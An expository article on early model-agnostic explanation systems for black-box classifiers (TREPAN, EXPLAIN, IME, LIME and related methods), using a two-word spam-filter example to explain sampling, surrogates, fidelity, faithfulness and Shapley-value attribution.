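# LIME and other early model-agnostic explanation systems for black-box classifiers

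## What it means to explain a classifier by querying it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, as a spam filter sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail. Most classifiers today learn from examples, and the result is often too complicated for a person to follow, even when every part is visible. Researchers call such a classifier a black box. Between 1996 and 2018, several groups built systems that explain a black box without examining its internal workings. These systems send the classifier inputs, record the outputs, and compute from the pattern which parts of an input mattered. The best known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which appeared in 2016.

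A classifier's features are the properties it takes as input, such as the words of a message or a patient's age. The instance is the single input whose prediction someone wants explained. Many classifiers return a class probability, a number between 0 and 1 such as 0.93 for "spam", while others return only the category, which can be written as 1 or 0. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, allows for both kinds of output and treats a classifier with several categories one category at a time.

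### The two-word filter

The running example for all the systems below is a spam filter that flags a message if it contains "prize", "wire", or both. Its input has one value for each word, 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, so the four possible inputs can be listed in full. Its output, f, is 1 if the message is flagged and 0 otherwise.

| "prize" | "wire" | Output f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 (the message to explain) |
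| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The message to explain contains both "prize" and "wire", so it is the input (1,1). Deleting either word alone leaves f at 1, because the other is still there. The output falls to 0 only when both are deleted. How much each word contributed to the flag therefore depends on how contribution is defined, and the systems define it differently.

### Query access

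Someone with query access to a classifier can send it any input and read its output, but cannot see its internal parts. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used queries to turn a neural network into a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in a category. Their system, TREPAN, does not depend on how the network works inside, and they noted that it could also extract trees from other opaque classifiers. A system is model-agnostic if it needs only query access and so works on any classifier.

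Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued for this approach in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. An engineer can replace the classifier and keep the same style of explanation, or use that style to compare two classifiers of different designs. The explanation can also use words or image patches even when the classifier works on numbers a reader cannot interpret. They conceded that some settings may require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and that a black box may be unacceptable there.

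Systems seldom use query access alone. TREPAN uses the network's training data to generate realistic feature values, and *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) notes that SHAP, a later family of methods, relies crucially on sampled data. A model-agnostic system does not need access to the classifier's internals, but it may still need information about what ordinary inputs look like.

The number of possible inputs also limits what querying can reveal. Four queries reveal everything about the two-word filter, but a filter that looked for 30 words would have more than a billion possible inputs, so the systems would have to generalise from a small sample.

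### Seven systems, 1996 to 2018

- TREPAN (1996) copies a neural network into a decision tree.
- EXPLAIN (2008), by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, measures how a prediction changes when the value of one feature becomes unknown.
- IME (2010), by Erik Štrumbelj and Kononenko, tries features in combination and divides the prediction among them by a rule from game theory.
- Explanation vectors (2010), by David Baehrens and colleagues, show which small change to the instance would shift the class probability fastest.
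- LIME (2016) fits a simple weighted sum of features to the classifier's outputs around one instance.
- Kernel SHAP (2017), by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, reweights LIME's calculation so that it yields the game-theoretic shares.
- Anchors (2018) searches for an if-then rule that almost always fixes the prediction. An early version appeared in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016).

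Practitioners still use two of these approaches widely. Of the 15 language-processing experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had used SHAP-based methods and seven had used LIME.

### The steps the systems share

Most of these systems follow the same four-stage procedure, though their outputs differ. *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) names the stages in its title. The system first chooses a single instance or a region of inputs to examine. It then alters the inputs. An altered copy of the instance is called a perturbation, and the rule for drawing perturbations at random is called the perturbation distribution. The system next sends the altered inputs to the classifier, and finally condenses the outputs into something a person can read, such as a score for each feature.

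Sometimes the condensed result is a surrogate, a simple predictive model that the system fits to the classifier's outputs and shows to people in the classifier's place. TREPAN's tree and LIME's weighted sum are both surrogates. Scholbeck and colleagues admit that LIME is a special case in their scheme because its last stage trains a model, but they count that training as a way of aggregating outputs.

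*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) classifies 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, by three choices the procedure leaves open: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise each feature's influence. A system can remove a word by deleting it, but it has to replace a patient's age with another value. TREPAN picks replacement values at random according to how often each occurs in the training data. For images, LIME replaces patches with grey.

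These choices can decide the result. Suppose a system perturbs the message (1,1) by deleting exactly one word at a time. It never produces the input (0,0), so every query returns 1 and neither word appears to matter. If the system instead deletes each word independently with probability one half, about a quarter of the perturbations are (0,0), and both words appear to matter even though the filter is the same. When features are correlated in real data, randomly replacing one without the other can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training set. Scholbeck and colleagues warn that some of the methods they review then depend on predictions from regions where the model had no data.

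### One prediction or the whole model

A global explanation describes a classifier across all its inputs, and a local explanation describes its behaviour around one instance. TREPAN gives global explanations, while the other six systems start from a single instance. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues connect this distinction to two decisions. A doctor deciding whether to act on one diagnosis needs to trust that prediction, whereas a hospital deciding whether to install the software needs to trust the model.

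A correct local explanation can mislead anyone who applies it to the whole classifier. The two-word filter flags every message that contains "wire", so the word "prize" makes no difference among those messages, though it makes a great deal of difference across all messages. Local explanations are attractive because a classifier too complicated to summarise as a whole may behave simply in a small neighbourhood. How large that neighbourhood is, and who chooses it, matters a lot for LIME.

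### Accuracy, fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier labels correctly. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's predictions match the classifier's on a stated set of inputs, and local fidelity is how closely they match near the instance being explained. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) notes that accuracy and fidelity are calculated the same way, except that fidelity uses the black box's predictions as the target instead of the true categories.

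An extracted tree's accuracy can be higher or lower than its fidelity, the share of cases on which it matches the network. Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on promoters, stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The extracted tree classified 87.6% of the test sequences correctly but matched the network on only 85.7%. The network classified 90.6% correctly. With two classes, these figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of the sequences, which raised the tree's accuracy but lowered its fidelity.

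Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko made a similar distinction between two levels of explanation. A model-level explanation describes how a particular classifier makes its predictions, while a domain-level explanation describes how the features relate to the true categories. Suppose "wire" occurs mostly in legitimate mail about bank transfers. "The filter flagged this message because it contains 'wire'" may still be a correct model-level explanation, even though it is a poor account of spam. The systems covered here give model-level explanations, which are informative about the world only to the extent that the classifier is accurate.

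Fidelity measures how well an explanation agrees with the classifier on the inputs that someone tested. A faithful explanation correctly describes how the classifier behaves, including on inputs that nobody queried. For example, the surrogate "flag a message if it contains 'prize'" agrees with the two-word filter on (1,1), (1,0) and (0,0), so its fidelity on those inputs is 100%, but it is wrong on the untested input (0,1).

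Authors use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" differently. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines fidelity as agreement with the mechanisms that the model used, which is closer to what others call faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use a still stricter standard for faithfulness, requiring an accurate account of the model's reasoning process. Queries alone cannot show that an explanation meets this standard. A programmer could build the two-word filter as an "or" test, as a count of suspicious words with a threshold of one, or as a table of four stored answers, and no query could distinguish these versions. Inferring reasoning from outputs requires assuming that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the work on measuring faithfulness relies on this assumption, usually without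 stating it.

They also thought strict faithfulness was an unrealistic standard, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must be inaccurate somewhere. They proposed judging faithfulness by degree instead, perhaps for particular tasks or regions of input. Ribeiro and colleagues had similarly conceded for LIME that often only a complete description of the model could be completely faithful. No agreed measure of faithfulness has emerged since. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

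Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and it is a poor guide to whether the explanation is faithful or useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because the highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the wrong predictions, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works. A faithful explanation can also look implausible. The LIME paper cites a medical dataset in which a patient's ID number was heavily correlated with the diagnosis. A faithful explanation of a classifier trained on it would list the ID number, which makes no medical sense but is what the developers need to know.

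For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. Anyone able to judge would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. One way to avoid this problem is to test an explanation method on a model simple enough to read, which *Evaluating Explainability* calls a white box check. The two-word filter allows a very small check of this kind.

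### Three meanings of "guarantee"

Papers on these systems often offer guarantees, and the word covers three different promises.

An estimation guarantee limits the distance between a sampled estimate and the true value. If the four inputs of the two-word filter are equally likely, the filter's average output is 3/4. A system that did not know this could estimate it by averaging the outputs of N random queries. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the estimate misses 3/4 by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²), which is about 1.3% for 1,000 queries and a margin of 0.05. The guarantee covers only the average. A filter that flagged every message except those with both words would also average 3/4, but it would treat the message (1,1) in the opposite way.

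A fidelity bound is a proven limit on a surrogate's error over a stated region of inputs. The surrogate "flag if 'prize' is present" has zero error over all messages that contain "prize", but not over a region that includes (0,1). In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) instead fix a minimum fidelity and look for the largest box around the instance in which the explanation meets that minimum at every point. With numerical features, such a box contains infinitely many points, so finitely many queries can certify it only approximately.

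A sufficient condition is a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) formally defines this as an abductive explanation and also requires that every feature in the set be needed to fix the prediction. For the message (1,1), the presence of "prize" is one such condition and the presence of "wire" is another. Either is a true explanation, but a reader shown only one would not learn about the other. The empty message (0,0) has only one sufficient condition, the absence of both words.

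Sufficient conditions can grow too long to be useful. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) describes a loan approval that might take six conditions to guarantee, including citizenship, length of employment and the age of the account. Income and debt ratio alone might lead to approval for all but 2% of the applicants who match on those two. The shorter rule is easier to understand, but it is no longer a sufficient condition, and the 2% figure depends on which applicants are counted. Anchors also gives up the guarantee in exchange for a shorter rule. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) describes an anchor as a probabilistic extension of a sufficient condition, one that is highly likely to preserve the prediction when the missing features are filled in according to some distribution.

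## TREPAN: copying a neural network into a decision tree

A neural network's behaviour depends on large numbers of numerical weights that are hard to interpret. By the mid-1990s several groups had written programs that turned trained networks into readable rules, but many of these programs worked only on networks with a particular design or training method. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, treated the task as a learning problem. A network can label any number of examples, so a learning program can learn from the network's labels as it would from other data. Their 1994 program produced rules, while TREPAN, which followed in 1996, produces a decision tree, which has the advantage of assigning a category to every possible input.

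### Learning from an oracle

In learning theory, an oracle is a source that supplies the correct label for any input. TREPAN uses the trained network as its oracle, so it treats the network's output as the correct label. It begins by replacing the true labels of the training examples with the network's predictions.

A decision tree's internal nodes are tests, and its leaves give the category. Conventional tree-building programs such as C4.5 use a fixed set of examples. Each split divides those examples further, so tests near the bottom of the tree may be based on only a few. TREPAN adds more by generating new inputs and using the network to label them. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs, training examples and generated ones combined, before choosing each split.

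The new inputs must reach the node in question. Below the tests "over 60" and "has chest pain", for example, each generated patient must meet both conditions. TREPAN makes a partial query, which fixes only those conditions, and draws each of the other features separately from its marginal distribution, which is that feature's own distribution in the training data. If 30% of the training patients smoke, about 30% of the generated patients will smoke too, whatever their other features are.

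### How the tree grows

TREPAN always expands the node where there is most fidelity to gain. It scores each node n by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network. A node that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10% and matches on half scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

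Each test in TREPAN's tree can combine several conditions. An input passes an m-of-n test if it meets at least m of the n conditions. For example, a patient passes 2-of-{fever, cough, not vaccinated} by meeting at least two of the three. A tree limited to one feature per test would need several nodes to express the same rule.

There are far too many possible m-of-n tests to try them all, so TREPAN starts from the best single-feature test and adds conditions one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. For example, it can move from 2-of-{a, b} to 2-of-{a, b, c} or 3-of-{a, b, c}. It compares candidates by their gain ratio, which measures how much a test reduces uncertainty about the category, relative to how finely the test divides the inputs. This search is greedy, so it can miss the best test.

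A node becomes a leaf when nearly all of its inputs appear to belong to one category. If p is the true share of inputs in the most common category, TREPAN keeps querying until the probability that p is below 1 − ε is less than δ. Craven's 1996 doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, describes TREPAN in full and gives the number of unanimous labels required as z²(1 − ε)/ε, where z is the point that cuts off the top δ of a normal distribution. Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05, which makes z about 1.645, so 52 unanimous labels are enough. The formula is approximate. If 5% of a node's inputs belonged to the other category, 52 random queries would still miss all of them about 7% of the time.

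The user also sets a maximum size, because a tree that matched the network closely might be too large to read. In the 1996 experiments the limit was 15 internal nodes, the number in a complete binary tree of depth four, so each tree had at most 16 leaves.

### The two-word filter as a tree

TREPAN can copy the two-word filter exactly. Suppose the four possible messages are equally likely. Splitting on "prize" alone puts (1,1) and (1,0), both flagged, on one side and (0,1) and (0,0), which have different outputs, on the other. This split has a gain ratio of 0.31. Adding "wire" without raising m gives the test 1-of-{prize, wire}, which separates the three flagged messages from (0,0) and has a gain ratio of 1, the highest possible value.

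The finished tree has one internal node and two leaves, and it agrees with the filter on every input. For the message (1,1), its explanation of the flag is "at least one of these words is present". This is true and complete, but it does not show how much "prize" and "wire" each contributed.

### Accuracy, fidelity and size

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease in 303 patients, recognising promoters in 468 DNA sequences, recognising protein-coding regions in 20,000 DNA sequences, and predicting the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes. They compared its trees with trees C4.5 learned directly from the data. The figures are averages over repeated training and test splits, and "conditions" counts every condition listed in a tree's tests.

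| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, TREPAN / C4.5 | Conditions, TREPAN / C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 / 17.5 | 20.8 / 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 / 11.2 | 23.8 / 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 / 155.0 | 36.0 / 155.0 |
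| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 / 20.1 | 20.8 / 20.1 |

On all four tasks, the copied tree was less accurate than the network but more accurate than the C4.5 tree, although its advantage over C4.5 on promoters was not statistically significant. Learning from the network's answers therefore seems to have given the tree some of the network's advantage in accuracy. This does not always happen. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied networks that predict a number instead of a category and found that surrogates with high fidelity could lose the network's advantage in accuracy, and in several cases did worse than a simple linear model trained on the original data.

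TREPAN's trees had fewer nodes than C4.5's on every task, but their nodes held more conditions. On the promoter task, a TREPAN tree listed about twice as many conditions as a C4.5 tree. Craven and Shavlik used size as a stand-in for comprehensibility and did not test whether people understood the trees. One tree in Craven's thesis gives reason to doubt that stand-in, because a reader could apply the tree by hand but would struggle to say what it means. It identifies protein-coding DNA with only two internal nodes, but one tests whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold and the other whether at least 14 of 28 do. Each condition is the presence or absence of a particular three-letter DNA word.

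On the promoter problem, the tree's fidelity of 85.7% means that it gives a different answer from the network on about one test case in seven, or roughly 67 of the 468 sequences. In those cases the tree describes a decision that the network did not make. A user who can run the network can spot the mismatch, but still has no explanation for that case.

Craven also used TREPAN to copy a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. The network decided whether each car should stop or continue. The tree matched about 90% of its decisions, and most of the mismatches came where the network rated the two actions almost equally, so these disagreements matter less. Craven and Shavlik gave no such breakdown for promoters in their 1996 paper.

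An overall fidelity percentage can also hide a complete failure on a rare category. If a filter flags 5% of messages, a tree that never flags anything has 95% fidelity but explains none of the flags. One remedy is to calculate fidelity separately for each category, which *Unifying VXAI* (2025) records in a review of evaluation methods.

### Inputs that never occur together

Drawing each feature independently can produce combinations that never occur in real data. Suppose half of the training messages contain both "wire" and "transfer", and the other half contain neither. Each word appears in half of the messages, so if TREPAN draws the words independently, a quarter of the generated messages contain both, a quarter contain neither, and half contain exactly one. Half of the queries are then about messages that never occur, and TREPAN may use some of its 15 nodes to describe how the network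 classifies them.

The stopping test has the same weakness because it relies on statistics about the inputs that TREPAN generates. With five such pairs of words, only one generated message in 32, about 3%, would have every pair matched as real messages do. If a network put all of those realistic messages in one category and everything else in the other, a leaf could have the wrong category for every real message and still fall within the 5% tolerance. Training examples that reached the leaf would reveal the mistake, but deep in a tree there may be none.

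Craven called the reliance on marginal distributions a significant limitation. The version of TREPAN in the thesis re-estimates them at a node when the training examples there differ enough from those higher up, which captures some of the dependencies between features. In tests on six tasks, this made almost no difference to fidelity. In one of those tasks, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, many features depend on each other, and fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95% when Craven turned off the generated queries and used only the training examples. But for heart disease and promoters, turning off the queries made the trees worse. Generated inputs help when they resemble real ones, which may be hard for a user to judge from a small sample of real data.

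This problem does not affect the fidelity figures in the table above, because Craven and Shavlik measured them on held-out real examples. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) notes more generally that a surrogate can be assessed on inputs from a different distribution than the one used to fit it.

A later system, TREPAC, has a formal guarantee. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) calculated how many queries a tree builder needs so that, with high probability, the tree's rate of disagreement with the classifier stays below a chosen limit. The limit applies only to inputs from the distribution that generated the queries, and the proof assumes that some tree of the permitted kind matches the classifier exactly. They tested TREPAC on language models that had to choose "he" or "she" for a person described by birth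 period, place and occupation. For a tree with 18 internal nodes and no errors on its training sentences, 321 queries gave 90% confidence that disagreement was at most 20%. There were only 360 possible sentences, so querying all of them would have given the exact rate. Ozaki and colleagues left open how to extend the guarantee to TREPAN's sampling method, which changes the distribution at every node.

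### Why a small tree cannot copy a complex classifier

The two-word filter is easy to copy because a single m-of-n test expresses its whole rule. A tree with 16 leaves can divide the inputs into at most 16 groups and must assign one category to each group. Suppose a lender's classifier approves anyone whose income exceeds their debts. On a graph of income against debt, the boundary between approval and refusal is a diagonal line. Tests such as "income over 30,000" split the graph only along horizontal and vertical lines, so the tree approximates the diagonal with a staircase. More nodes make the steps smaller, but no finite tree of this kind matches the line exactly.

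Extra nodes do not always raise fidelity much in practice either. Craven found that fidelity kept rising with tree size on a task about the stress pattern of English words, but barely rose on the promoter task, where the networks gave weight to many of the 57 features. Curved boundaries are a problem even when a tree has to describe only the area around one input. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the fidelity of ordinary decision trees levelled off or fell once the network being explained had more than two or three layers.

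Some classifiers can be copied exactly into a decision tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a result showing that any random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, can be rewritten as a single tree that behaves identically. But the smallest such tree may be too big to read, and checking whether a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case.

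Whole-model surrogates remain in use. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for answering questions about a classifier's decisions, can work from a tree of depth three fitted to a neural network's labels. More capable systems can now produce much closer copies, but the copies are long. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) let the language model GPT-6 Astra query 32 models that predicted outcomes after a stroke. It wrote formulas that reproduced an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for a standard formula of the kind an analyst might fit. Its formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the standard ones. Liu and Yang say the formulas can be tested, but that a clinician couldn't take them in at a glance, and they expect that shortening them would make them less faithful.

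In 1996, Craven suggested that when a complete description of a network was too complex to understand, it might be useful to hold some features constant and have TREPAN describe the network only for inputs with those values. Twenty years later, Ribeiro and colleagues still considered it an open challenge to explain a whole complex model in a way that was both faithful and readable. Their system, LIME, explained single predictions instead, as EXPLAIN, IME and explanation vectors had done before it.

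## EXPLAIN and IME: dividing a prediction among feature values

EXPLAIN, which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko developed at the University of Ljubljana, treats one feature's value at a time as unknown and measures how much the prediction changes. It can give a score of zero to a feature that matters when another feature would produce the same prediction without it. To fix this, Kononenko and Štrumbelj developed IME, which considers every combination of known and unknown features.

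### EXPLAIN: one unknown feature at a time

Most classifiers do not accept a blank in place of a feature value. EXPLAIN therefore replaces the value with each of its possible values in turn, queries the classifier each time, and averages the answers. If f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the class of interest, the score of feature i is

score(i) = f(x) − Σ p(a) × f(x with feature i set to a),

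where the sum runs over the feature's possible values a, and p(a) is how often each value occurs. A positive score means that the actual value makes the class more likely than it would be if the value were unknown. For a numerical feature such as age, EXPLAIN divides the range into intervals and uses the midpoint of each, as Robnik-Šikonja (2018) describes in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*. The method is cheap. Ten features with five values each need at most 50 queries.

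Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko offered three ways to compare the two probabilities. The formula above subtracts one from the other. The second subtracts their logarithms, which gives the difference in bits of information. The third, the weight of evidence, subtracts the logarithms of their odds, where the odds are the probability of the class divided by the probability of all other classes combined. The choice affects which features look important. Rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and from 0.89 to 0.99 are both differences of 0.10, but their weights of evidence (using base-2 logarithms) are 0.58 and 3.61.

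EXPLAIN can detect some features that matter only in combination. Robnik-Šikonja gives the example of a class that depends on whether the number of 1s among three binary features is odd or even, while a fourth feature is irrelevant. All three values are needed to determine the class, so removing any one of them lowers a perfect classifier's probability for the correct class from 1 to 1/2. Each of the three features therefore scores 1/2, and the fourth scores 0.

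### Why redundant features score zero

EXPLAIN fails when either of two parts of the input would be enough to produce the prediction. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko illustrated the method with the class C = A1 ∧ (A2 ≡ A3), which is 1 if A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3, and 0 otherwise. The table gives each feature's score for the predicted class, assuming a perfect classifier and equally likely feature values. Each row covers two of the eight possible inputs.

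| A1 | A2 and A3 | Class C | Score of A1 | Score of A2 | Score of A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | different | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | equal | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, neither requirement for class 1 is met. Changing a single feature can satisfy only one of them, so the class stays at 0 and every feature scores zero.

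The two-word filter has the same problem. Removing either word alone from the message (1,1) leaves the output at 1, so EXPLAIN gives 0 to both words. The other two ways of comparing the probabilities also give 0, since they compare the same two equal numbers.

These zeros correctly show that changing either word alone would not change the output, but they are misleading if a reader takes them to mean that neither word matters. Robnik-Šikonja says the method's main disadvantage is that it can give unintuitive results like these when a concept contains an "or" or when features duplicate each other.

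Trained classifiers can behave in the same way. In one of the Monks data sets, a group of artificial test problems, the class is 1 if the first two features are equal or the fifth feature is 1. In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2013), Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a neural network on this problem and explained its prediction for an instance that met both conditions. Changing any single feature did not alter the prediction, so a method that changes one feature at a time would have given every feature a contribution of zero.

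### IME: every subset of features

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, introduced the fix with the expression (1 OR 1), which is the two-word filter applied to a message containing both words. Each value's importance shows only when the other value is also unknown. Their method, which their group calls IME, therefore considers every subset of the features. A 2009 version retrained the classifier on each subset, which required the training data and the learning algorithm. The 2010 version only needs to query the classifier.

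For a set S of features, IME defines

Δ(S) = (average of f when the features in S keep the instance's values) − (average of f over all inputs).

Both averages give equal weight to every possible combination of values for the unknown features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko chose equal weights to avoid assuming that some values matter more than others.

For the two-word filter, the average output over all four inputs is 3/4. Once either word is known to be present, the output must be 1. So Δ is 1/4 for "prize" alone, 1/4 for "wire" alone and 1/4 for the two together. The remaining task is to divide the 1/4 for the pair between the two words.

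In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in game theory, how to divide what a group of players earns together. In his solution, the players join one at a time, and each is credited with the amount by which the total rises when they join. This credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. If "prize" joins first, it raises Δ from 0 to 1/4, and "wire" then adds nothing. In the other order, the credits are swapped. Each word's average is therefore 1/8, and the two contributions sum to 1/4, which is the difference between the output, 1, and the average output, 3/4.

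With n features, the contribution of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × (Δ(S with i) − Δ(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and s is the size of S. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the contributions sum to the total, which for IME is the prediction minus the average prediction.
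- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set have equal contributions.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set has a contribution of 0.
- Additivity: adding two games together adds each player's contributions. For a classifier that averages the outputs of many decision trees, a feature's contribution is therefore the average of its contributions to the separate trees.

EXPLAIN does not have the efficiency property. In the odd-or-even example, its scores sum to 3/2 although the prediction is only 1/2 above the average. IME gives each of the three features 1/6. In the example where A1 is 0 and the other two features differ from each other, EXPLAIN gives every feature zero, while IME gives 1/6 to A1 and 1/24 to each of the others.

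The next table compares the two methods on all four messages, with equally likely values and scores for the class "flagged".

| Message ("prize", "wire") | Output | EXPLAIN | IME |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/8 and 1/8 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1/2 and 0 | 3/8 and −1/8 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 and 1/2 | −1/8 and 3/8 |
| (0,0) | 0 | −1/2 and −1/2 | −3/8 and −3/8 |

For the message (1,0), IME gives the absence of "wire" a contribution of −1/8, even though adding the word would leave the message flagged. If nothing else is known about a message, learning that "wire" is absent lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2, and the contribution includes half of that drop. EXPLAIN's score, not IME's, is therefore the right one for finding out whether editing one word would change the output.

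### Estimating the contributions by sampling

The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, and computing Δ for just one subset can mean averaging over a huge number of inputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoided both calculations with random sampling. To estimate the contribution of feature i to the prediction for instance x, IME repeats these steps:

1. Put the features in a random order.
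2. Draw a random input y, with every input equally likely.
3. Build an input that has x's values for feature i and every feature before it in the order, and y's values for the rest.
4. Build another input that is identical except that feature i has y's value.
5. Query the classifier on both inputs and subtract the output for step 4 from the output for step 3.

The estimate is the average of these differences over m repetitions. The two inputs differ at most in feature i, so each difference measures what that feature adds to the prediction in one random context.

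For "prize" in the message (1,1), "wire" comes first in half of the orders, so both inputs contain "wire" and the difference is 0. In the other half, "wire" takes its value from y, and the difference is 1 if y contains neither word, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. Overall, the difference is 1 in one repetition out of eight, so the average approaches 1/8, the exact contribution.

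The idea of sampling orders is much older than IME. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) traces it to a 1960 paper by Mann and Shapley. The 2026 paper also uses each random order for all the factors at once, so the estimated contributions sum to the correct total for any number of samples. IME samples each feature separately, so its estimates may sum to slightly more or less than the total.

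### Accuracy and running time

The number of samples IME needs depends on how much the differences vary. If their variance is σ², then keeping the error below e takes about

m = z²σ²/e²

samples per feature, where z is about 2.58 for 99% confidence. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so σ² is at most 1. For an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated that the worst case is about 65,000 samples per feature, however many features there are. For the two-word filter, σ² is about 0.11, and roughly 7,300 samples are enough.

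The calculation assumes that the average is approximately normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not need this assumption, requires about 106,000 samples for the same margin and confidence. The 99% confidence level applies to each feature separately, so with 20 features, the chance that at least one estimate misses by more than the margin is about 18%.

In practice the variance was well below the worst case. Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested eight types of classifier on 23 data sets. On small artificial data sets, where they could calculate the exact contributions, about 1,000 samples per feature gave what they considered a reasonably low error, and more than 10,000 brought the estimates very close to the exact values. But 1,000 samples are often too few for a margin of 0.01. At the highest variance they recorded, 0.44, the formula gives a margin of about 0.05 with 1,000 samples,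 and reaching 0.01 takes about 29,000. A margin of 0.05 may be good enough for seeing which feature contributes most, but it is too coarse to rank features whose contributions are close.

On a 2 GHz laptop, generating an explanation with an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence was almost instant for the smaller data sets and took under a minute for most of the larger ones. The exception was a heart-rhythm data set with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of one of the classifiers took more than an hour. Running time grows with the number of features, and each query to the classifier usually takes longer too. Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded that IME was less suitable for several hundred features or more, though they doubted that anyone could understand an explanation that long anyway.

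Their 2013 version takes more samples for the features whose differences vary most. This reduced the error for a given number of queries, and the method could explain predictions with a few dozen features in real time. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) combines sampling with regression and reports errors up to 11 times lower than those of Permutation SHAP, a popular method that also samples orders. IME also led directly to SHAP. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early version of the SHAP work, describes its approach as an extension of Štrumbelj's method.

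### Tests with people

Štrumbelj and Kononenko reported in 2010 that cancer specialists found IME's explanations of breast cancer predictions very useful. According to Robnik-Šikonja, specialists who examined such explanations agreed with the contributions assigned to the feature values. These responses are evidence that the explanations were plausible to specialists, but not that they were faithful to the model.

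An experiment in the 2013 paper measured understanding more directly. Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave 122 computer science students seven examples of a model's predictions and asked them to work out its predictions for four new cases, using pencil and paper. Each student did this first without explanations and then with every feature's contribution shown. In one task, the model used temperature, humidity and the insect's length to predict how often crickets chirp, but only temperature mattered. In the other, the model predicted the percentage of insects killed by an insecticide.

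The students made significantly smaller errors with the explanations, in every group and on both tasks. However, they always received the explanations in the second round, after some practice. Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave 66 of the students a different task in each round to reduce the effect of practice, and they thought practice was unlikely to help much on such short and simple tasks.

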